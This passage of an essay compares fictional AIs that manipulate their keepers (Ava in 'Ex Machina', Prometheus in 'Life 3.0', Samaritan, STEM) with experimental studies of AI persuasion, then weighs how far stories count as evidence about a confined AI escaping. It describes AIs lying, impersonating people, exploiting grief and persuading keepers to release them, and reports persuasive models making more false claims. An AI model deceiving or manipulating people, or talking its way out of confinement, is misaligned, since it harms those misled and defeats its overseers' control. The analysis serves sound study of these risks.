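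The two kinds also overlap. Ultron recruits two orphans by exploiting their hatred of the man whose weapons killed their parents, but they leave him when they learn his plan. Even in *Terminator Genisys* (2015), part of the standard killer-robot series, Skynet is about to enter the world's devices as an operating system that people are eagerly waiting to install.

### The machines compared

Prometheus has two rows because it serves the Omegas in the prelude of *Life 3.0* and acts for itself in the breakout.

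| Machine | Whom it influences | What it knows about them | What it offers or threatens | Does it lie? | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELOPe, *Avogadro Corp* | Company staff, later other firms and countries | Emails, chats, phone calls | Wording to suit each reader; trouble for anyone who investigates | Yes, in other people's names | Servers, allies, weapons, survival |
| Busy Child, *Our Final Invention* | Its makers, hypothetically | Human knowledge in general | Wealth, long life, safety from rivals; possibly threats | Barrat leaves this open | A way out, then control of everything |
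| Samantha, *Her* | Theodore | His emails, files and voice | Help, company, love | Not outright, but she omits her other loves until he asks | Love and experience, no power |
| Samaritan, *Person of Interest* | Officials, recruits, strangers | Almost anything surveillance can record | Security, a purpose; death for opponents | Yes, above all about who is in charge | Great power, until its destruction |
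| STEM, *Upgrade* | Grey, and Eron before him | Grey's grief, and his body from the inside | Movement and revenge | Yes, it hides its part in the attack | Grey's body |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* | Caleb | What he tells her and what his face shows | Affection and a shared escape | Probably, about her feelings and plans | Freedom |
| Prometheus, prelude | Audiences and voters | Their tastes, opinions and level of education | Entertainment, honest-seeming news, jobs, peace | Mostly about who is speaking | World government for the Omegas |
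| Prometheus, breakout | Steve, then the public | His typing, his wife's public life, later his face and her diaries | His wife's return | Yes | Freedom, then the world |

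## How the persuasion in the stories compares with measured AI persuasion

Caleb reprograms the doors and Steve plugs in the laptop because their authors wanted them to. Since late 2023, researchers have put real AI systems into conversation with large numbers of people and measured how far those people move. The systems are language models, which generate text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of them is a confined superintelligence. But the stories also rest on some fairly ordinary assumptions about persuasion, which experiments can test:

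- A detailed profile gives a reliable hold on a person. Nathan relies on this when he picks Caleb from his search history.
- Greater intelligence brings greater persuasive power. This is why Barrat is so sure that the Busy Child would win.
- Emotional attachment turns into costly action, as it does for Caleb and Steve.
- Mass media can move whole electorates wherever the persuader wants, as the Omegas' channels do.

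### The 2025 study of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested more people and more models than any earlier study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities paid 76,977 UK adults to chat by text with one of 19 models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions, and then rated the statement again. People could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

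Averaged over everything the researchers tried, the models moved people by 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to the model instead moved them about 3 points more. Among some participants the team contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then looked for what made a model more persuasive. The table gives the published figures from Hackenburg and colleagues.

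| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a trained predictor, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first two rows describe a kind of post-training, which is any training after a model has learned from its main body of text. The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.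 Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not measurably increase its persuasiveness.

Companies' own post-training mattered even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The researchers found that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting (the written instructions given to a model) by up to 27%.

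The model was most persuasive when instructed to present a lot of information. Each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two methods that campaigners regard well, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

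As the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. By the study's estimate, a model with every advantage combined would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of its claims would be false.

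The false claims seem to be a by-product of the success rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many factual claims probably starts to run out of accurate ones.

Ava works on Caleb very differently. She says little, asks questions, and tells him mostly true things about his own situation. The closest match among the tested methods is deep canvassing, one of the weakest. But the experiments measured opinions on public policy, while Ava needs Caleb to do something, which turns out to be a different problem.

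### What a profile is good for

The 2025 study tested several ways of using personal information to make a chatbot more persuasive. In one version, the researchers gave the model the person's first rating and their written reasons for it. In others, they also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, to train the chatbot or the predictor that chose its replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by as much as one point.

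In a smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect. In ten-minute online debates, 900 Americans each argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents also received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. Giving human opponents the same facts did not make them more persuasive.

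The 81% includes both the effect of personal data and the difference between GPT-4 and a human. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.48, so the personal data raised the odds by roughly half, which is still far more than the 2025 study found.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their two GPT-4 conditions, and their estimate of 81% has a margin of error from 26% to 161%. A study of that size can detect only a large effect, so if the real effect is small, any statistically significant result will exaggerate it.

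The rules of the debate probably matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so picking an argument that suits the listener could make a big difference. A model in the 2025 study had about seven turns and could try many arguments until one worked. Salvi's team suspects that the personal facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style hardly changed, and that would fit this explanation.

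The participants also had to defend a side in a debate, and most debates left them more attached to it. The only exception was debating GPT-4 when it had their personal data. Personal facts may be more useful for persuading someone who is arguing back than someone who has agreed to listen.

In its review of earlier work, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, and that tailoring messages to personality or moral values might work better than using demographic facts. That may be right, but the amount of information used can't explain the conflict, since Hackenburg's team used more than Salvi's and gained less from it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. There is less evidence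 than public worry would suggest. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tested personalisation.

A profile probably helps a little in changing someone's political opinions. But the stories often use profiles to choose whom to persuade. Nathan uses Caleb's search history to pick him out of a whole company, not to write better arguments, and Prometheus picks Steve because Steve's wife has died. The experiments assign people at random and then vary what the model says to them, so they don't measure how well a machine could find the one person who is likely to give in. A profile could be very useful for finding that person even if it were nearly useless for improving what the machine says.

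The AIs in the stories also have a different kind of information about people than the AIs in the studies. Knowing that a man is 45 and votes Conservative is very different from having his dead wife's diaries, and an experiment comparing the two is unlikely to get ethics approval.

### Intelligence, skill and speed

More computing power made models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 study. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training, and each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. They found no reliable increase among commercial models, where every company uses its own methods. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were probably much larger than the March version of GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive. The overall trend implies that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading ones would gain only 3.2 points.

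The result counts against the idea that persuasive power simply rises with general ability. Two versions of the same model can differ more in persuasiveness than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. But size is a crude measure of intelligence, and a much more intelligent machine might find methods that none of these models used.

The most impressive results so far come from a direct contest between AI and human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations collected between October 2025 and May 2026. The contestants included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional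 fundraisers and held a three-week tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments outperformed the AI average. Of the listeners who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

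The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how well each of their conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have said at any point. After eight hours they used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion, but only in text conversations with strangers about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or people the listener already knows and trusts might be more persuasive than the experts in their study. Spoken conversation could also change the result.

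The AI won mainly by writing more. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Vinge's imagined prisoner also needs only to be faster than his guards, not cleverer, and this experiment gives that argument some support. Bostrom suggested a slow text link, which he expected to help only slightly. In this experiment a slow link reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about a third, which is more than a slight help, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

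The listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a small, measured example of the problem in Good's argument, that people have to rely on advice they can't check.

### From attachment to action

In the stories, a machine that wins someone's affection can usually get that person to act. Researchers have measured people's affection for chatbots and whether chatbots can get people to act, but the main studies measured the two separately.

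The best controlled study of attachment is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and gradually confided in the user. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their personal lives or politics.

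People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and better understood, by 10 points. They were a little more willing to rely on the chatbot and confide in it. They were also somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, which is the question Caleb is supposed to judge. The moderately warm version produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put people off.

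Attachment and enjoyment diverged over the month. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, their sadness at parting grew. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and warm versions made this more common. Talking with a warm chatbot for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives.

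Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no effect on most of the measures. The warm versions seemed more personal to people even without memory. If this holds more widely, a machine could seem to know someone intimately with little information about them.

To measure attachment through behaviour, Kirk and colleagues offered people the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after one conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned them to the two groups at random. Saying goodbye took only a few extra minutes, and the researchers didn't ask participants to lie to a friend, break a rule at work or risk their job for the chatbot.

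Warmer feelings may not lead to action. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots with different personalities asked people for charitable donations, using more or less emotional language. These variations affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

But AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Participants also gave an average of about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

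The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts worked well on opinions but was the weakest of eight methods for getting people to sign. One of the better methods was to ask for a small commitment and build up to a larger one, which is how Prometheus gets Steve from typing "yes" to connecting a laptop. The differences between the methods were fairly small, however, and all eight worked.

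Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signatures mostly among people who did. This suggests a different reading of Caleb, who already thinks it is wrong to imprison and erase a conscious being. Ava has to get him to act on his beliefs more than change them. A keeper who privately agrees with the machine may be in more danger than one who has never thought about the issue.

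AI persuasion also affects what people do with small amounts of money. In the contest with experts, the researchers gave each listener £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose one of five books. With ordinary search placement, 22% picked a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected from random choice. That share rose to 61% when an AI shopping assistant was told to persuade them.

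These are real actions, and some of the effects are large. But the actions are legal and take little time or money, and the people involved had no strong reason to refuse. When the researchers offered the charity listeners another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable effect. It is still unknown whether an AI that can persuade people to sign a petition could also persuade them to betray an employer, or what part love would play.

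### Moving an electorate

In *Life 3.0*, the Omegas win elections in one country after another. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI on voters in real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. The effects were larger in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. According to notes on the Lin study, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

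So AI can move voters in more than one direction. The 707 positions in the other study were also politically balanced. But 3.9 points is much less than the 9 or 10 that chatbots achieve on policy issues, presumably because most people have a firm view of the candidates by the time of a presidential election. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the results would carry over to a real campaign.

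That knowledge might or might not weaken the persuasion. Labels saying that an AI wrote a message have not made it less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg's team cites. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. The Omegas' deception about who owns their channels would therefore help them a good deal.

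Conversation also has an advantage over broadcasting, the Omegas' main method. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four chatbots arguing for immigration all persuaded people better than a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, so the result compares two formats more than it compares human and machine. Conversation would also have little effect overall if few people were willing to sit through it.

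An illustration with round numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a conversation with an AI moves people by 10 points on average, that 20% of voters have such a conversation, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is then:

10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.8 points

The first and last figures are close to those in the 2025 study. The 20% is invented and probably too high, since people outside a paid survey have little reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot. The 40% depends on when the effect is measured. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about 15% of it remained. Using 15% instead of 40%, the average shift would be only 0.3 points.

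Even a shift of 0.8 points on a 100-point attitude scale can change much less than 0.8% of the vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 20 will still vote against her, and someone who moves from 80 to 90 was already going to vote for her. Only people near the middle are likely to change sides. If voters were spread evenly along the scale and all moved 0.8 points in the same direction, about 0.8% of them would cross the midpoint. In a polarised country, where most people are close to one end or the other, far fewer would. Those who do change sides may also not vote.

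A shift of that size could still decide a close election. The petition experiments suggest that AI might gain more by getting existing supporters to vote than by converting opponents, which attitude scales would largely fail to capture. But none of this evidence points to landslides in country after country, especially if other parties also have chatbots.

The Omegas do hold most of the world's attention, and they keep it for years. No experiment has given an AI either advantage. Hackenburg's team notes that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more. If so, Tegmark was right to have the Omegas spend two years building an audience before they try to change anyone's mind. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether thousands of small attempts at persuasion would add up or people would get used to them.

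### One chosen keeper

The experiments may make keepers look easier to persuade than they would be in a real confinement. Someone who changes a rating from 40 to 55 in a paid survey risks nothing, while a keeper who releases a dangerous machine could lose his job or his life. The keeper would presumably also have had warnings, rules and colleagues to consult.

The experiments may also make keepers look safer than they are. Most of the conversations lasted less than 15 minutes and were with strangers who had agreed to take part. A confined AI might talk to the same few people for months, learn what each of them responds to, and try again after every failure. Kirk's four-week study is the nearest comparison, but its chatbot wasn't trying to get anything from its users. The average effect of 13 points is also the wrong measure, because the AI only needs one keeper, perhaps the loneliest or most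 sympathetic, to take a single action.

These results also don't set a limit for later systems. In 2021 an AI built for debating could not match professional debaters, and by 2026 general-purpose models were beating world champions at persuasion in text. The gains came largely from better training and instructions, which developers can keep improving. However, some psychologists think there are hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, whoever is doing it. If so, a superintelligence would reach the same limits as a good debater, only sooner. Existing experiments can't show whether such limits exist, because the most persuasive system tested so far may still be well short of them.

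## When a story counts as evidence about AI

Nobody has run an experiment in which one person guards a dangerous machine for months while it tries to get out, so people who argue about what would happen often cite a film instead. On Y Combinator's podcast, someone who thought *Ex Machina* was excellent asked Murray Shanahan, who advised on the film, why it had left out Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being. The question judged one writer's fictional robot by a rule that another writer had invented for his own. Shanahan replied that the laws also come from science fiction and that Asimov wrote them to make great stories.

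*Fictional evidence* is an invented event that someone treats as an observed case when judging what is likely. According to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky first described this mistake in a 2003 talk. He explained it in full in 2007.

### Films remembered as history

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time when he tried to introduce advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But they would ask whether a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet.

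Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had cited Vinge's character Tunç Blumenthal as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the hardware had never existed. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast.

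A story can be weak evidence of what its author expects. *Ex Machina* is very weak evidence, since Garland mainly wanted to write about consciousness. Tegmark had thought hard about the future of AI, but he doesn't offer the plots in *Life 3.0* as forecasts.

Yudkowsky also objects that a story can't express uncertainty. He parodies one that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to choose what the hero carries, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". *Ex Machina* likewise shows only one way the week could go, the one in which Caleb lies about the first blackout.

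A film also leads people to ask a very specific question. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He treats the idea that AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, and estimates that it takes about 98 bits of evidence just to make it worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence. He thinks the worst damage is that people stop using their own imagination when they borrow another author's.

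The same mistake can make people too relaxed about AI. Eden found that critics of AI risk often attacked film plots, and that some attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to distance themselves from them. An implausible plot about killer robots is not evidence that AI is safe. A believable film such as *Ex Machina* may mislead people more, because they have less reason to be on guard.

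### Good-story bias

Bostrom described a related problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this *good-story bias*. He asked when the reader had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

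Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to give dramatic scenarios less credence and boring ones more. He thought this might raise the total probability of disaster, so the bias doesn't show that people worry too much. He also offered his premise about where our intuitions come from only as a supposition, and he called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

If good-story bias exists, it should strongly affect stories of persuasion. If Caleb reported the first blackout at dinner and went home on schedule, *Ex Machina* would be over in half an hour. Keepers who do their jobs are therefore rare in fiction, however common they might be in reality. Shaw holds out in *Person of Interest*, but only after thousands of simulated escapes, which are dramatic in themselves. An escape caused by a tired technician plugging in the wrong cable would also give the actors little to do. The bias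 would lead viewers to overestimate how likely seduction is compared with both successful confinement and ordinary carelessness.

### Why detail convinces

The details that make a story believable also make it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from a basic law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every case in which Caleb steals the card and Ava escapes is also a case in which Ava escapes, so the combination can't be more likely than the escape alone, whether or not the two events are related. People who judge the combination more likely commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

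In the best-known example, the two psychologists described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Two of their other experiments are closer to storytelling. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion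 and suspension together, more than three times as high.

Students ranked a murder as more likely when they read that the suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than when they read only that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind immediately. Good screenwriters look for similar motives. In Ex Machina, Caleb's dead parents and Nathan's plan to erase Ava make the escape easier to believe, even though each is another detail that has to be true for the story to happen.

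The forecasters have a partial defence. Some of them may not have thought of an invasion of Poland until they read the question, and someone who learns of a plausible cause should raise his estimate of the result. But he should then rate a suspension of diplomatic relations from any cause as at least as likely as one that follows an invasion. Similarly, if *Ex Machina* shows a viewer a means of escape he had overlooked, he can reasonably raise his estimate that a confined AI would get out somehow, as long as he rates escape by Ava's exact route as less likely than escape by any means.

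### Six steps out of the house

For Ava to escape as she does in the film, Caleb has to become attached to her, distrust Nathan, keep her secret, steal the card and change the locks, and then nobody must stop her. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of all six is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

If each of the six steps in Ava's escape plan has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 26% chance. Each step would need a probability of about 89% to give the plan an even chance. Even 80% seems too high for the last step, since Nathan was dragging Ava back to her room when Kyoko stabbed him. The 26% figure also applies only if Nathan has already built Ava, picked Caleb for his loneliness and shut the two of them in a remote house.

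This kind of calculation can go badly wrong, as Yudkowsky argued in a later post on what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

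Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded. By the time Caleb steals the card, he has lied to Nathan for days and learned that Ava is about to be erased, so 80% is probably too low for that step. People also tend to avoid very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Splitting the theft into getting Nathan drunk, taking the card and getting into his computer would make eight steps and cut the answer to 17%, even though the events of the film are the same.

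Yudkowsky recommends never estimating an outcome's chance by multiplying the probabilities of its successive stages. That seems too strict. The multiplication is sound, though the answer is only as good as the probabilities used. He had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter added that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time.

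### Ten other ways out

Ava's long odds do little damage to the general claim that a confined AI could get out by persuading people, because that claim doesn't depend on Caleb. Suppose there are ten independent routes and each has only a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by imagining scenarios favours a plan made of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A viewer of Ex Machina could easily overrate Ava's plan and underrate the chance that some plan or other would succeed.

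The 40% figure assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful. In *Life 3.0*, Prometheus can impersonate Steve's wife, hide an attack inside a film, fake a hardware fault or plant a puzzle in the credits. These routes all work only if Prometheus wants to get out and is much cleverer than the Omegas, so they fail together if either condition is false. In every row of this table, each of the ten routes has a 5% chance on average, but the chance that at least one works varies a great deal.

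| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 40% |
| There is a 50% chance that the AI is capable enough, and then each route works 10% of the time | 33% |
| There is a 10% chance that the AI is capable enough, and then each route works 50% of the time | 10% |
| They all work or all fail | 5% |

A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If each failure carries a 50% chance that the keepers shut the machine down for good, ten otherwise independent attempts together have just under a 10% chance of success. But a machine that learned from its failures would do better on later attempts, and nobody would notice if a puzzle hidden in a film went unsolved.

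All these probabilities are invented. They illustrate that counting routes is of little use without knowing what the routes have in common, especially how persuasive the machine is. More stories don't provide that knowledge. Ten films about escaping AIs aren't ten independent findings, since their writers watch each other's films and face the same pressure to entertain.

### What a thought experiment can establish

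Philosophers and physicists have learned a lot from invented cases, so a story isn't worthless just because nobody observed its events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives the example of Galileo, who refuted Aristotle's theory that heavier things fall faster without needing an experiment. If Aristotle were right, a cannonball tied to a musket ball would fall faster than the cannonball alone, because the pair is heavier, but also slower, because the lighter musket ball would hold the cannonball back.

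The philosopher Roy Sorensen describes one large class of thought experiments as refuting a claim by showing that something it rules out is possible. *Ex Machina* counters in this way the idea that a locked-up machine is harmless as long as its keeper is free to refuse to help it. Caleb is free to refuse, but he helps Ava anyway, for reasons that viewers can follow.

But an imagined case may rest on a hidden mistake. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite, because a spear thrown at its edge would either fly through or hit something beyond. Mathematicians have since described spaces that are finite but have no edge. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained that thought experiments about personal identity often leave out the background conditions, and wanted philosophers to use science fact instead of science fiction. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan says that Ava learned to read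 faces from the world's phone cameras. We can't learn from the film whether such training would produce a near-perfect lie detector.

Critics can also answer a thought experiment by changing its ending. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. He thought she would learn something new when she first saw a red tomato. In Daniel Dennett's version, someone shows her a bright blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she already knows every physical fact about colour. Each version makes the other less convincing. A version of *Ex Machina* in which Caleb tells Nathan about the blackout would be just as coherent as Garland's, so the film shows that a keeper might give in, but it can't tell us how often keepers would.

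Philosophers disagree about whether a whole novel or film can serve this purpose. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, think it can do so better than a bare philosophical example, because the detail draws readers in and makes them care about what happens. They also report an experiment in which people picked up invented "facts" from a story and were sure they had already known them. The detail that helps a viewer imagine being Caleb can also give them false beliefs.

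Currie, in *Book Symposium*, accepts that fiction sometimes gives us reasonable beliefs but thinks its defenders have made ambitious claims without looking for evidence. According to Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, Currie's complaint is that nobody tests the lessons of fiction as scientists test theirs. Boyd answers that scientists also depend on bold imagination and often overturn their own results. That is true, but they overturn results by testing them, and nobody can test Ava, the fictional AI in *Ex Machina*.

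### Who writes the answers

*Ex Machina* is useful even to someone who thinks its plot unlikely, because it exposes a weakness that is easy to overlook. Nathan expects Caleb to try to free Ava and thinks he has caught him in time, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. A laboratory running such a test could keep the examiner away from the door controls. The film also gives people shared examples to argue about, including the "Garland test".

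The Omega team shows a different weakness of confining an AI, which is that it does nothing to protect the public from the people who own the AI. Tegmark gives figures for the money, so readers can check that part of his story, but he gives none for how well the videos persuade people.

Persuasion is especially easy to make succeed in fiction because the writer decides both what is said and how the listener responds. In Ex Machina, Garland wrote both Ava's question about whether Caleb is a good person and Caleb's discomfort. In Life 3.0, Tegmark wrote the Omegas' campaigns and decided that voters would love them. An engineer can object that a lock in a film wouldn't open that way, but nobody can prove that Caleb would have refused to help Ava.

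Superhuman persuasion is even harder to depict, because writers can only use arguments they can think of themselves. They can show methods a gifted human might use, as Garland mostly does, or skip the conversation and report that the machine won, as Barrat does. Neither approach is evidence of how well a machine with better arguments would do.

A viewer's own reaction, at least, is real. Someone who caught himself hoping that Caleb would open the doors in *Ex Machina* has learned that a well-made appeal can put him on a prisoner's side within two hours. But a human writer, an actress and a film crew made that appeal, and he had nothing to lose by giving in to it.

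## What the stories did to public opinion

*Ex Machina* earned about $37 million in cinemas worldwide, while the decade's two *Terminator* films earned about $440 million and $260 million. Box office figures leave out people who watched at home later, but they roughly indicate scale. If *Ex Machina* changed what the general public thinks about AI, it did so with perhaps a tenth of the audience that each *Terminator* film had.

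Few people think of a film first when someone mentions AI. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% named science fiction. The *Terminator* films or Skynet led with 35 people, fewer than 2% of the sample, ahead of *I, Robot* with 15, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* with 12, HAL or *2001* with 10 and *Star Trek* with 5. *Ex Machina* isn't among these five.

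These answers don't support Eden's complaint that the public pictured AI danger only as a robot uprising. Of the 260 people who mentioned something bad about AI, 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, 39 surveillance and 38 lost jobs. But many people typed only a word or two, and 554 of them mentioned robots, some of which presumably came from films.

The surveys of science fiction audiences asked about films, television and games, so they reveal nothing about readers of *Life 3.0*.

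### People who find *Her* realistic

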